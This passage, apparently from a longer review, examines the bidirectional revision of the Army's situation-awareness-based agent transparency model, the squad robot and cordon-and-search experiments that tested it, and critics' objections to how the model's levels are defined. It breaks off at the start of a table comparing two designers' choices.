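The 2014 model lists what an agent should show its operator. This suits an agent that does one job while a person watches it or approves its proposals, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought it might not be enough for complex military environments. Newer agents made more use of machine learning and had to balance priorities while their surroundings changed, so information about them could soon be out of date. Agents were also starting to share tasks with people, so each partner's next step depended on what the other was doing.

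Their own experiments also suggested a need for two-way communication. RoboLeader's reasons helped operators who knew little about the surroundings but not those who could see the hazards on both routes. An operator's knowledge changes during a mission, so an agent needs up-to-date information about it to adjust its explanations. The squad robot's display showed what the robot perceived the squad to be doing but had no control for correcting the robot's mistakes.

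None of these experiments tested two-way communication, so at most they show a need for it. The argument that it would work relies mainly on research on human teams.

### Who does what

Research on teams has found that people coordinate better when they know about each other as well as about the task. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues adopted its distinction between taskwork information, such as procedures and constraints in the environment, and teamwork information, such as each member's abilities and how their roles depend on each other. The 2014 levels mostly cover taskwork. The revision adds teamwork transparency, which covers each member's responsibilities and the information the agent holds about its teammate's role.

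Part of this addition comes from Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Lyons described two kinds of information a robot should communicate. "Robot-to-human" information concerns the robot's purpose, task, methods of analysis and surroundings. "Robot-of-human" information concerns the robot's human teammate, and Lyons divided it into a teamwork model and a human state model.

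Under the teamwork model, a robot shows which tasks are its own, which belong to the human, and how much autonomy it currently has. This helps the human predict what the robot will do. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues adopted this division of labour and included tasks that need both partners.

Suppose a robot is responsible for spotting holes in a field while a soldier watches for people. If fog blocks the view of the robot's camera, a status display can show that the camera has stopped working. A teamwork display can also show that nobody is now looking for holes.

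The human state model covers the person's mental, emotional and physical condition. Lyons suggested that a robot could offer to take on more work when it detects that its teammate is overloaded, offer information when the person seems frustrated, and raise an alert or even take control when fatigue becomes dangerous. The Dynamic SAT model concentrates on roles and reasoning and includes little about the human's condition. But Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe agents that take over when an operator is overloaded, and these agents would need some way to detect the overload.

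In his doctoral dissertation, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) points out that teammates can know different things as long as their knowledge leads them to expect the same things. For example, a soldier doesn't need to know how a robot detects holes, but does need to know when it can't detect them.

### What the human discloses

Bidirectional transparency means that the agent also has access to the human's goals, reasoning and projections. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that an operator needs to know the agent's plan and reasons to intervene effectively, and that the agent needs information about the operator's intent, constraints and overall objective to find the best plan.

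In their example, an agent plans around a constraint, z, that no longer matters. A display that lists z only shows the operator the problem. To get a better plan, the operator also needs a control for removing z, and the agent needs software that can plan again without it.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore want every part of the display to allow "tweaking" by the human, either to correct the agent's information or to provide instructions and facts it lacks. Providing something new may be much harder. The operator can switch z off if it is already a setting in the planner, but there may be no setting for a danger the agent's designers never thought of.

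An instruction to ignore z also needs a time limit. The next intelligence report might make z important again, and by then the operator may have forgotten the instruction. Listing ignored constraints beside active ones would reduce this risk.

"Bidirectional" communication can be quite limited. Lakhmani distinguishes it from transactional communication, in which messages form a continuous loop and each side responds to the other. If an operator switches off z and the agent silently makes a new plan, information has flowed both ways. In a transactional exchange, the agent might reply that the river route is now 20 minutes faster and ask whether to take it. Lakhmani thinks the Dynamic SAT model comes closer to transactional communication than the original did.

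### The loops between the levels

The revision also describes how an agent's decisions develop over time. It changes the names of the three levels to Goals and Actions, Reasoning, and Projections, and links each to the other two. Feed-forward links run from the plan towards its predicted outcome, and feedback links run the other way.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate all six links with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign.

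| Link | What changes | The vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals and Actions to Projections | Choosing a plan limits the outcomes the agent can expect | It chooses the tree, so it now predicts reaching the tree and not the sign |
| Goals and Actions to Reasoning | The plan determines which constraints and opportunities matter | It considers only those that affect the trip to the tree |
| Reasoning to Projections | New considerations change the forecast and its uncertainty | It meets an obstruction and revises its forecast to include it |
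| Projections to Reasoning | Experience of its own limitations and past results changes how the agent reasons | After reaching the tree, it takes the obstruction into account when planning the trip to the sign |
| Reasoning to Goals and Actions | A better grasp of the constraints suggests a new plan or goal | It picks a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction |
| Projections to Goals and Actions | A gap between forecast and progress makes the agent plan again | It gets stuck in a mud puddle, and its new goal is to get out |

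The new goal then changes the vehicle's reasoning and forecast, so the feed-forward links come into play again.

A designer can use these links to work out which parts of a display need updating together. When the vehicle changes its goal from reaching the sign to escaping the puddle, a display that still shows the old arrival time is misleading. If the designer leaves a level off the screen, the operator could miss a change at that level that affects the others.

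The example does not specify how far progress must differ from the forecast before the agent should plan again. A vehicle stuck in mud clearly needs a new plan, but one running two minutes late may not. Like Rao and Georgeff's landing system, the vehicle needs a threshold for reconsidering its plan, and the operator needs to know that threshold.

### The operator's privileged loop

Terrain and weather influence the agent's decisions by changing the conditions it faces. The human can also intervene directly in any of the three components, by giving input on the current plan, questioning the reasoning or adding information about the likely outcome. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call this a "privileged loop". The agent can give the human information that may change their mind, but it has no equivalent power to change the human's plan, so authority stays with the human.

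*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a follow-up report by Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), explains how an operator might use the loop. In its example, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot is behind schedule and the task has become more urgent. The operator can increase the importance of timeliness and then assess the agent's revised plan, or suggest sending an unmanned aircraft and have the agent work out what would happen.

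Some invented numbers show how these methods differ. Suppose the agent rates the robot 3 out of 10 for timeliness and 9 for concealment, and the aircraft 9 for timeliness and 4 for concealment. If *w* is the weight on timeliness, each vehicle's score is:

score = *w* × timeliness + (1 − *w*) × concealment

| Weight on timeliness | Ground robot | Aircraft | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
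| 0.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 | Ground robot |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Ground robot |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 7.5 | Aircraft |

The agent's choice changes when the weight passes about 0.45. An operator who raises it from 0.3 to 0.4 gets the same plan as before and may conclude that the agent ignored the instruction. The display needs to confirm the new weight and should ideally show how close the agent is to changing its choice. Asking for the aircraft directly avoids this problem but does not change the agent's priorities, so its next plan may also be too slow.

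The privileged loop also gives the operator's mistakes more influence. Wrongly rejecting a recommendation in RoboLeader affected one route, but a mistaken instruction to ignore a constraint could affect every later plan. This is a good reason for the agent to show what a correction would change before acting on it.

### What the revision predicts

The 2014 model predicts that operators will make better decisions about an agent's proposals when they can see more of its reasoning. The revision implies that the proposals themselves will improve when the human is also transparent to the agent. In *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent*, Chen hypothesized that this transparency would support the agent's planning and performance.

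In the earlier example, an agent makes 100 recommendations, 30 of them wrong. A better one-way display might help the operator catch more of the 30. If the operator could also supply missing information, the agent might make only 20 wrong recommendations. An experiment that scored only the operator's responses would not measure this improvement.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also expect two-way communication to help with information overload, because people can specify what they need. This is plausible for an operator who can switch off an unhelpful detail, such as the age of RoboLeader's reports. But entering requests and answering questions could take more attention than it saves.

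They also hope that a reciprocal relationship will reduce bias. They cite a 1997 study of flight planning by Smith, McCoy and Layton, in which a decision aid made a poor recommendation. Of the participants who saw it before exploring the problem themselves, 36 percent chose it. The study documents the bias but didn't test two-way communication as a remedy. It suggests that an agent should ask for the operator's priorities before recommending anything, since seeing the recommendation first may influence those priorities.

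The earlier experiments cannot test the loops. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments measured static decisions, with each trial "a frozen slice of time" independent of earlier trials. In 2019, Lakhmani called the Dynamic SAT model "untested", and his own experiment examined only part of it.

A fuller test would use a continuous mission, in which one decision affects the next, and three groups of operators who can all see the agent's reasoning. The first group could not send the agent information, the second would enter information themselves, and the experimenter would automatically supply the same information for the third. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much the information helps the agent, and comparing it with the second would show how much entering the information burdens the operator.

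### What the agent would need to be told

Even a well-informed human teammate may struggle to state a goal precisely. Barnes and colleagues explain that military intent usually combines several aims, such as reaching an objective as quickly as possible with the least loss of life. The military calls the overall objective the "commander's intent", and soldiers may abandon the chosen plan if they find a better way to achieve it. An agent given only the plan cannot determine when to abandon it.

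The full IMPACT system, as opposed to the simulation used in the transparency experiments, already supported some two-way communication. Operators chose a play and set priorities for timeliness, sensors and weapons, and the agent showed how well each of its plans met those priorities. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, operators could also revise the agent's constraints and ask for more of its rationale. Buttons and menus were enough for this because the designers had decided in advance what an operator might want to express.

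They considered adding a chat box to the simulation so that operators could raise points the designers had not foreseen. They warned that either the human would need extensive training or the agent would need a robust ability to read natural language. Barnes and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the command "put a glass of water down". A person looks for a table, but a robot that takes the words literally might put the glass on the floor or drop it.

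One compromise was Controlled English, which restricts the vocabulary to a particular field. Software using it worked with a human partner on intelligence analysis in a laboratory, although Barnes and colleagues thought it might fail when new elements entered the situation. Large language models have since made everyday instructions much easier for software to interpret. The agent still has to work out whether "don't worry about the bridge" refers to the risk of crossing the bridge or the order to watch it, and then turn the instruction into a change its planner can use.

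People also leave a lot unsaid. Members of a practised team anticipate what others need, partly because they can infer one another's thoughts and intentions, which psychologists call theory of mind. Barnes and colleagues wrote that agents lacked this ability, and concluded that the human team is an imperfect metaphor for people working with software. But they did not think an agent needed a complete theory of mind. In the program PsychSim, simulated agents use models of one another to decide how to act. Its developers demonstrated it in a simulated school with a teacher, students and a bully.

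A squad robot may have to rely on this kind of inference, because a soldier under fire has no time to enter goals and reasons. But the inference can lag behind events, as the robot's plan recogniser did when the sniper fired.

Chen acknowledged that two-way transparency can be "quite challenging to implement in real time", even though the idea is simple. According to the Army press release, the interface must keep up with events without overwhelming the human, and it might use sound as well as pictures.

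### Refinements after 2018

The 2018 diagram has arrows running both ways between the components, which makes it hard to see what happens first. Barnes and colleagues redrew the loops with a time step. Feed-forward links describe changes at the current moment, *n*, and feedback links describe changes that affect the next moment, *n* + 1. The vehicle's forecast of reaching the sign belongs to moment *n*, and its detection that it is stuck becomes an input to the new plan at *n* + 1.

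In her 2021 briefing, Chen still presented the model as three levels, without the loops, but said that human and machine need to understand each other's intent, reasoning and expected outcomes. One open problem she listed was how to tell people about abilities that a learning system has recently acquired. For example, if a vehicle learns to cross mud, an operator who remembers it getting stuck will keep sending it the long way round unless told about the new ability. Another was how to produce explanations in real time.

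It may be better to tell an operator about the vehicle's new ability in a briefing before the mission, when there is more time to ask questions, than on a display. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (2021), co-written by Eric Holder, who also co-wrote the 2019 report, follows two-way transparency throughout a system's life. People can gain or lose their understanding of a system during its design, marketing, training, use and updates.

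Army-funded researchers outside the original group have also tried to turn the model into a shared planning display. Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, object that the SAT model does not describe how best to highlight changes or support negotiation. They discuss the 2014 version, but their objection largely applies to the revision too, because its loops explain why information changes without specifying how to show the changes.

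Their proposal, called Goal Terrain, is a map of the team's goals, resources and constraints that highlights differences between the plan and what has happened. In their example, one person, two ground robots and an unmanned aircraft must deal with a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The aircraft can watch for enemy fighters or search for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the display shows how this affects the convoy's arrival and offers options such as bringing in more resources or diverting the convoy. The team can then negotiate over the options or relax a constraint to create more.

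Showing only what has changed might reduce the overload that worried Chen and her co-authors. But Goal Terrain was still a concept sketch in 2023, and Carraway and colleagues left building and testing it to future work. Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI as Collaborative Partner* that in much research on human-AI teams, people still supervised agents that followed orders, and the two took turns speaking in complete, unambiguous sentences.

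## Later squad robot studies: unreliable robots and two-way communication

In the first squad robot experiments, participants watched a robot that made no scripted errors, and they could not give it any information. The Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida later introduced errors in the last experiment with the Autonomous Squad Member, then ran two more experiments with a different simulated robot that asked its human partner questions.

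### A robot that misreads the situation

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, had participants look for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course. According to the U.S. Army's account of the study, the squad's soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted them and responded incorrectly.

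The robot always displayed its action, the reason for it and the outcome it predicted. In some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decisions. Each participant saw both a reliable and an unreliable robot, each with and without this added logic.

Both displays therefore covered the three levels of the SAT model, apart from uncertainty. The experiment compared a short explanation with a longer one, so it can't show how people would have judged a faulty robot that gave no explanation.

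Neither the errors nor the extra reasoning changed participants' target detection, workload or situation awareness, but the errors did change their opinion of the robot. After seeing a mistake, participants rated the robot as less reliable. These ratings recovered only slowly after the robot stopped making mistakes, and participants remained less confident in their ratings for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the unreliable robot less and found it less likeable, intelligent and safe.

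The longer explanation did not prevent this damage, and it raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Wright suggested that detailed explanations might offset some effects of errors in particular tasks.

One reason may be that the errors were easy to spot. Participants could compare the robot with soldiers who were always right, so they didn't need to see its logic to know that it had gone wrong. The logic could still have helped them predict its next mistake. For example, if the display showed that the robot had mistaken a crouching soldier for an injured one, an observer could doubt it in similar situations and trust it elsewhere. An overall reliability rating would not show whether participants had learned to do this.

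In a Dutch study, *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) found that a robot's unexpected deviation reduced trust when the robot was less transparent, but trust remained stable when it was more transparent. The additional information did not increase workload.

These results are compatible if people distinguish between surprises and mistakes. An explanation can show that a robot had a good reason for a strange detour, but it can't make a wrong action right. Kox and colleagues also varied the outcome of the robot's work, and the outcome had a consistent effect on trust across both levels of transparency, so a good explanation did not seem to make up for a bad result.

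### How long one mistake should count

People who keep doubting a robot after seeing it make a mistake may still be well calibrated in their trust. The mistake is evidence that the robot is fallible, and a few later successes don't cancel that evidence.

A simple statistical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how much the estimate should change. It assumes that the robot is equally likely to succeed at each event and that the observer starts with no idea how likely that is:

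chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (events seen + 2)

| Events seen | Estimate after no errors | Estimate after one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 86% | 71% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% |

The gap narrows as successes accumulate but never closes completely, which resembles the slow recovery in participants' ratings. The observer should also be less certain of the estimate after one error than after an unbroken run of successes. It was therefore reasonable for participants to be less confident in their own ratings, although their confidence may have dropped too far.

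Doubt would be more worrying if it led soldiers to ignore good information from the robot. The experiment could not test this, because participants evaluated the robot but did not decide whether to act on its advice. In RoboLeader, by contrast, the group with the lowest trust in an unreliable adviser made the best decisions.

### A robot that asks about priorities

In a cordon-and-search operation, some soldiers seal off an area while others search inside it. Lakhmani used a simplified version of this task in his dissertation experiment. A simulated robot searched a building, and the participant watched the surroundings and clicked buttons to identify people, vehicles and possible threats. If somebody approached the entrance, the participant alerted the robot, which chased away anyone who went in.

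Forty people, with an average age of 21, each completed four scenarios of about six minutes. Lakhmani varied two features of the robot's interface:

- **Communication.** In the one-way condition, the robot only displayed information. In the two-way condition, it also asked "What is your current priority?" during each event, and the participant clicked either "Information Flow" or "Robot safety".
- **Information about the team.** One display contained icons for the robot's goal, reason and projected outcome. The other added a second set of icons for what the robot understood the participant's goal, reason and projected outcome to be.

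Lakhmani called the two-way condition "transactional", but acknowledged that this system could not support a continuous exchange. The participant answered isolated questions and could not start a conversation.

He expected the questions to improve awareness and trust, but also to increase workload and errors. Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance*, appear to describe the same experiment, so the conference paper is probably not a separate test. The dissertation gives these averages:

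| Measure | Robot's icons, no questions | Robot's icons, questions | Both sets of icons, no questions | Both sets of icons, questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct identifications (of 28) | 27.3 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| Missed events | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 66% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.7 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |

Across both displays, the robot's questions slightly but significantly reduced correct identifications, from 26.9 to 26.5, and increased missed events from 0.84 to 1.15. Participants did not press the wrong button significantly more often. They had six seconds to identify each event, and the robot's question appeared on a different screen, so some probably ran out of time. Lakhmani suggested that spoken answers would interfere less with a task that people do by looking and clicking.

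The questions reduced correct identifications only when the display showed the robot's icons alone. Participants did best with this display and no questions. Adding the questions, the second set of icons or both reduced their correct identifications by 0.6 to 1 per scenario. Lakhmani compares this to the communication overhead in human teams, the time and attention that members spend keeping each other informed. The effect was small in this experiment, where people identified about 95 percent of events correctly, but it could matter more in a task where they were already struggling.

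### More information, but no clear gain in awareness

Situation awareness barely changed, even though participants in the two-way condition had an advantage. The robot asked them one of the awareness questions, "What is your current priority?", with almost the same two answers. The second set of icons also displayed the participant's priority. Lakhmani estimated that the icons showed the answers to between half and two-thirds of the awareness questions.

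Comprehension came closest to a statistically significant improvement (p = .07). When the robot displayed its understanding of the participants, they answered 77 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 72 percent when it did not.

Lakhmani reports the same nearly significant result for projection and treats both results as reasons to develop the second set of icons further. But projection scores averaged 43 percent with either display, and the statistics reported for projection are identical to those for comprehension. They look like a copying error, so only the comprehension result gives any reason to continue developing the icons.

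Participants may have had little reason to look at the second set of icons, because they already knew their own goals and the simulated robot never misunderstood them. In real use, a soldier would check such icons to find out whether the robot had misunderstood the squad.

Workload did not differ significantly in any comparison. Lakhmani takes this to mean that the extra demands were too slight for participants to notice but large enough to affect performance. A designer who relied on workload ratings alone could miss such an effect.

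### A more likeable robot without more trust

Trust scores did not change significantly with either the questions or the additional icons. Lakhmani suggests that a question with two possible answers may not have seemed much different from no question, or that a stronger influence, such as reliability, may have outweighed the effect of the questions.

The wording of the questionnaire could also explain the result. Its items, such as "Automation is deceptive" and "I can trust automated systems," are about automation in general. A participant could have formed a new opinion of this robot without changing their view of automated systems, so the result is weak evidence that two-way communication has no effect on trust in a particular robot.

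Participants did, however, rate the robots that asked questions as more animate, likeable and intelligent. Lakhmani had told them they were working with a different robot in each scenario. The average intelligence rating rose from 3.67 to 3.91 out of 5.

The robot's performance had not improved. Lakhmani sees a possible advantage in a robot seeming intelligent, because people then tend to go along with it, which mixed-initiative work sometimes requires. As with the squad robot's fuller displays, this tendency would be a drawback whenever the robot was wrong, particularly if people assumed that it used their answers.

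A 2020 Air Force study by Guznov, Lyons and colleagues also separated useful information from efforts to make a robot seem like a teammate. It varied the robot's transparency and its "team orientation", which included elements meant to improve group cohesion. Lyons had developed the idea of "robot-of-human" information that the 2018 revision of the SAT model drew on.

Greater transparency had benefits and limitations. Team orientation was ineffective and possibly harmful, and a later account of the study reports no effect on situation awareness. These findings don't directly contradict the revised SAT model, because its teamwork information concerns each partner's role and responsibilities. Unlike a message such as "we're a great team," a message such as "I'm watching the north door" lets a soldier work out which door still needs watching.

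### Correcting the robot

*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which 32 participants did a similar cordon-and-search task and could tell the robot that it was mistaken. When the robot identified a person in the sealed-off area, it asked whether its assessment was accurate. If the participant said no, a second window offered a choice of possible explanations.

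To test whether the robot's communication style mattered, the researchers compared a directive style with a nondirective one. In research on human conversation, where the distinction comes from, a directive speaker is dominant, precise and often contentious, while a nondirective speaker is friendly, tactful and encouraging of other people's ideas. Participants worked with one of the two styles during periods of high and low task load.

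Task load affected performance more than style did. Style had some effects on response time and workload, which the researchers thought might be because the styles gave different feedback. If so, designers should focus more on whether the robot confirms a correction than on how polite it sounds.

This experiment comes closer to the two-way exchange that Chen and her co-authors proposed, because the human's answer could contradict the robot. But both groups could answer, so comparing them can't show whether two-way communication is better than one-way.

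The 2022 report also overstates the earlier evidence. It cites the 2020 study of robot errors as showing that people trust a more transparent agent more. That study found that additional reasoning increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information, and that the robot's mistakes affected trust more.

### What scripted conversations can test

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues predicted in 2018 that an agent would plan better if it had access to the human's goals and reasons. The dissertation experiment could not test this prediction because its simulation was "canned", meaning that events followed a script. Participants could not use the second set of icons to prevent the team from failing, and answering the robot's question took time but did not help the robot plan better.

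The experiment therefore measured a drawback of two-way communication but not its main expected benefit. Participants made an average of 0.45 fewer correct identifications in a six-minute scenario because of the questions. If preventing one robot error is worth as much as one correct identification, the answers would need to prevent roughly one error every 13 minutes to justify the interruption. A much lower rate could be enough if the robot's errors were dangerous, but the questions might not be worthwhile at all if answering them caused a soldier to miss an armed attacker.

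The scripted robot followed some of the revised model's logic. Events during the search changed its goals, reasons and projected outcomes, and its icons showed these changes. Participants could see the results of the loops, but could not use the "privileged loop" to change a goal, remove a constraint or suggest another plan. The 2022 experiment let participants correct an assessment, which is only one part of that loop.

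Giving people more control may not be enough, because they may not use it. The 2022 report describes an experiment by Fong and colleagues in which an operator and a remotely controlled robot could question each other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, although some finished what they were doing first. No participant asked the robot anything. They said they could infer its state from its performance, but their explanations showed that they misunderstood how it worked.

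This is a problem for a design that relies on the human to notice when the agent needs information. A robot can ask instead, but too much communication can degrade performance, so Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, proposed a computational framework for deciding whether and when a robot should communicate.

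Lakhmani's robot asked the same question during every event. A more selective robot could first work out whether the answer would change its plan, and stay silent if it would take the same route whether the soldier prioritized information or safety. An interruption might be worthwhile when the two priorities led to different routes, and the soldier would then see the answer take effect.

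## What critics found unclear in the three levels

The Army researchers used labels such as SAT 1+2 and SAT 1+2+3 for their displays, which makes their experiments look like repeated tests of the same treatments. Other human factors researchers compared the displays and found that those with the same label could show quite different information. They doubted both that the experiments supported the model and that its levels were clear enough to test.

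The most detailed criticism comes from researchers who study nuclear control rooms. In 2019, Gyrd Skraaning, Greg Jamieson and two co-authors wrote *New Angles on Automation Transparency* for the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) summarised the 2019 argument for the US Department of Energy and reviewed the newer evidence in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*.

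### Objections from outside the Army programme

Skraaning and colleagues fault the SAT model for weak conceptual foundations, ambiguous content and structure, "conceptual overreach" and unconvincing early tests. They also call it the most ambitious model of its kind and say it had dominated human factors research on transparency for more than five years.

They also object to the word "transparency". In human factors, it means an operator can see what the automation is doing and why, but in fields such as remote control and computer networking, it means nearly the opposite, that the technology works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues call these meanings "seeing-into" and "seeing-through", and suggest the older term "apparency" for seeing-into.

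A designer has to choose between the two approaches, and Skraaning and colleagues' main example of a bad choice is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system that was hidden from them. Hidden automation can also work well. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of traction and saves thousands of lives a year, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to explain it to drivers as it works.

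The SAT model helps designers who have already decided to show an agent's workings, but it does not help them make that decision. This limitation matters less for the agents the Army tested, because an operator has to see a recommendation to judge it.

Skraaning and colleagues also think researchers tie transparency too closely to trust. Trust has many sources besides the information on a display, and transparency may have effects that do not depend on trust. In the IMPACT search mission, for example, an operator could reject a plan built on a wrong assumption without trusting the agent any less in general. Chen and her co-authors expected better decisions to come mainly through better-calibrated trust, so their account would miss this more direct effect of transparency.

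In her 2017 review, Adella Bhaskara pointed out that the amount of information at each level varied between studies, and that only three of the five experiments she covered used the SAT levels to define their displays. A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft also found inconsistencies in how interfaces expressed the model, according to Skraaning and colleagues.

*A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) covers the wider family of models that includes SAT. Skraaning and colleagues place Lyons's model of human-robot transparency and Johnson and colleagues' Coactive System Model in the same family, but describe the alternatives to SAT as largely untested. A designer who finds the SAT levels unclear therefore has no well-tested replacement.

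Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019) object in *Transparency* that earlier research on transparency in robot swarms assumed perfect communication. Real swarms have limited bandwidth and too many members for an operator to follow, and their behaviour emerges as their surroundings change. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) describe transparency in robot collectives as covering algorithms and control mechanisms as well as visualisations.

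A designer who applies the SAT levels to a swarm may find it hard to tell whose goals and reasons the display should show. Suppose each of 200 robots follows a rule to stay two metres from its neighbours, and the swarm splits in two around a building without any robot having planned it. A Level 2 display could show every robot's rule accurately without explaining why the swarm split. Level 1 is also difficult to apply, because a robot's "current" position is only an estimate when messages arrive late.

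### The verdict on verification and validation

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish between verifying the model, which means checking that interfaces express the levels consistently, and validating it, which means checking that people perform as the model predicts. They conclude that it would be "premature to accept SAT as either verified or validated".

Critics found inconsistencies that make verification harder. Within single designs, information that belonged to one level appeared at another level or at more than one. Interfaces from the same laboratory were also inconsistent with each other. These problems make validation harder too, because if operators do badly with an inconsistent display, the model may be wrong or the display may have represented it poorly.

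The best evidence critics found to validate the model was that performance and trust improved as levels were added, but they called even this evidence "fickle". Evidence on situation awareness was sparse, and the effects were weak. The critics did not mention the helicopter experiment by Roth and colleagues, published the same year, in which a fuller display improved awareness of mission planning.

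Critics also wanted experiments to include a baseline control condition. This is hard for a planner such as IMPACT because the plan itself is Level 1 information, so a display with no levels would leave the operator with nothing to accept or reject. One alternative is to have people do the task without a recommendation, as Gegoff and colleagues did.

The two sides interpret the same workload results differently. Skraaning and colleagues say the lack of significant differences in workload fails to confirm the model's prediction. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues see it as a good result, because people could use more information without a significant increase in workload. The 2014 prediction was that workload would rise but good design could offset part of the increase. It included no estimate of either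 effect, so an experimenter can't say how much extra workload would count against the model.

Skraaning and colleagues appear to make two mistakes in their 2020 report. They credit the model to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but Chen and her co-authors developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory. They also call the main RoboLeader report an Air Force report, although their own reference list gives the Army laboratory as its publisher.

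The second slip is in the reported effect of the squad robot's display on situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues call this effect small but give it as η² = 0.6–0.7, which would be extremely large. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report .061 and .066, so the decimal point is probably off by one place. The corrected values are about medium, so "small" slightly understates the effect.

### Where the model's own texts disagree

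Skraaning and colleagues find the levels' content and structure ambiguous but give no examples. The examples that follow come from comparing the model's main texts with each other and with the displays.

In the 2018 article, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the levels "independent" when they introduce the original model and "interrelated" when they present the dynamic version. Both descriptions can be true of a display's content, but each level's effect on people might also depend on the other levels. The Army experiments could not show whether it does, because each fuller display included everything in the simpler one.

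Some invented scores show the problem. Suppose participants answer questions about a robot using four displays, and the results follow one of two patterns.

| Display | Correct answers if the levels work independently | Correct answers if predictions help only alongside reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAT 1 | 60% | 60% |
| SAT 1+2 | 62% | 62% |
| SAT 1+2+3 | 72% | 72% |
| SAT 1+3 | 70% | 61% |

In the first pattern, predictions add 10 points whether or not the display also gives reasons. In the second, they add 10 points with reasons but only 1 without them. An experiment that adds the levels one at a time, in order, produces only the first three rows, which are identical in both patterns. The fourth row, with predictions but no reasons, is needed to test whether an operator in a hurry could do without the reasons, as Chen and her co-authors suggested in 2014.

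The 2014 lists also have a simpler overlap, because Chen and colleagues include the agent's "history of past performance" at both Level 2 and Level 3. If a vehicle has completed nine of its last ten searches, that record may be why the agent chose it, and it also suggests how likely the next search is to succeed. A designer whose display gives only the record cannot tell from the lists which level it belongs to.

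It is harder to tell which level uncertainty belongs to. Chen and colleagues define it at Level 3 as uncertainty about the agent's projections, but their examples apply the term more widely. They put missing information about the present, such as radio signal strength, at Level 2 for the squad robot, and an old weather report at Level 3 for the multi-vehicle planner. The later squad robot display used auras to mark uncertainty about things the robot had already detected.

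Bhaskara describes another feature of the 2016 version of that display that fits the definition better. Solid red blocks showed how much of a resource the robot was predicted to use, and a half-transparent block showed that it might use more. In that version, the display with uncertainty combined uncertainty about the present and the future. It did not improve awareness any further, but the experiment can't show whether either kind would have helped on its own.

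Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues place uncertainty at Level 3 because, they argue, projections depend on many factors the agent may not know precisely. This is reasonable, since uncertainty about an obstacle also makes the arrival time uncertain. But a forecast also depends on the robot's position, battery and goal, so the same argument could move most of Level 1 into Level 3.

The squad robot's simplest display may also have contained some Level 2 information, because Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues list the main influence on the robot's reasoning under Level 1. If this influence was similar to the "motivator" added in the next display, participants could already see part of the robot's reasoning in the simplest one. The experiment would then have underestimated the value of Level 2, which might help explain why adding the motivator alone brought no reported gain in comprehension. Bhaskara's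 2016 description of the simplest display does not mention this influence. The display may have changed between versions, or one of the descriptions may be inaccurate.

The age of RoboLeader's reports is the clearest case of the same information being assigned to different levels. Wright and colleagues placed it at Level 2 because they treated it as additional reasoning. In 2014, Chen and colleagues had discussed the age of information under Level 3, because older information is less reliable. Wright and Chen co-wrote both publications. According to Bhaskara, Wright and colleagues said the number did not imply any confidence or uncertainty on the agent's part. This explains their choice, but an operator who reads that a report is six hours old will probably use its age to decide how much to trust it.

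How the report's age is classified affects what designers learn from the experiment. If it is Level 2 information, the harm it appeared to cause is a reason to avoid explaining too much. If it is Level 3 information, the result shows only that a bare number is a poor way to express reliability, which gives designers no reason to shorten the explanation.

The squad robot results make the levels even harder to distinguish, because participants' comprehension improved when the experimenters added predictions, which are meant to support projection instead. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude that all three levels together support comprehension and projection better than the first two alone. Their results support this conclusion, but it is weaker than the claim that each level supports its own kind of awareness.

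### Five items and two designers

This exercise shows how these ambiguities could affect a new design. An unmanned aircraft is searching a valley for a lost hiker. Two designers, Ann and Bilal, divide the same five pieces of information among the SAT levels. Each can justify every choice they make by citing the model's texts or the Army's displays.

| Item on the display | Ann's choice | Bilal's choice |
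| --- | --- | --- |
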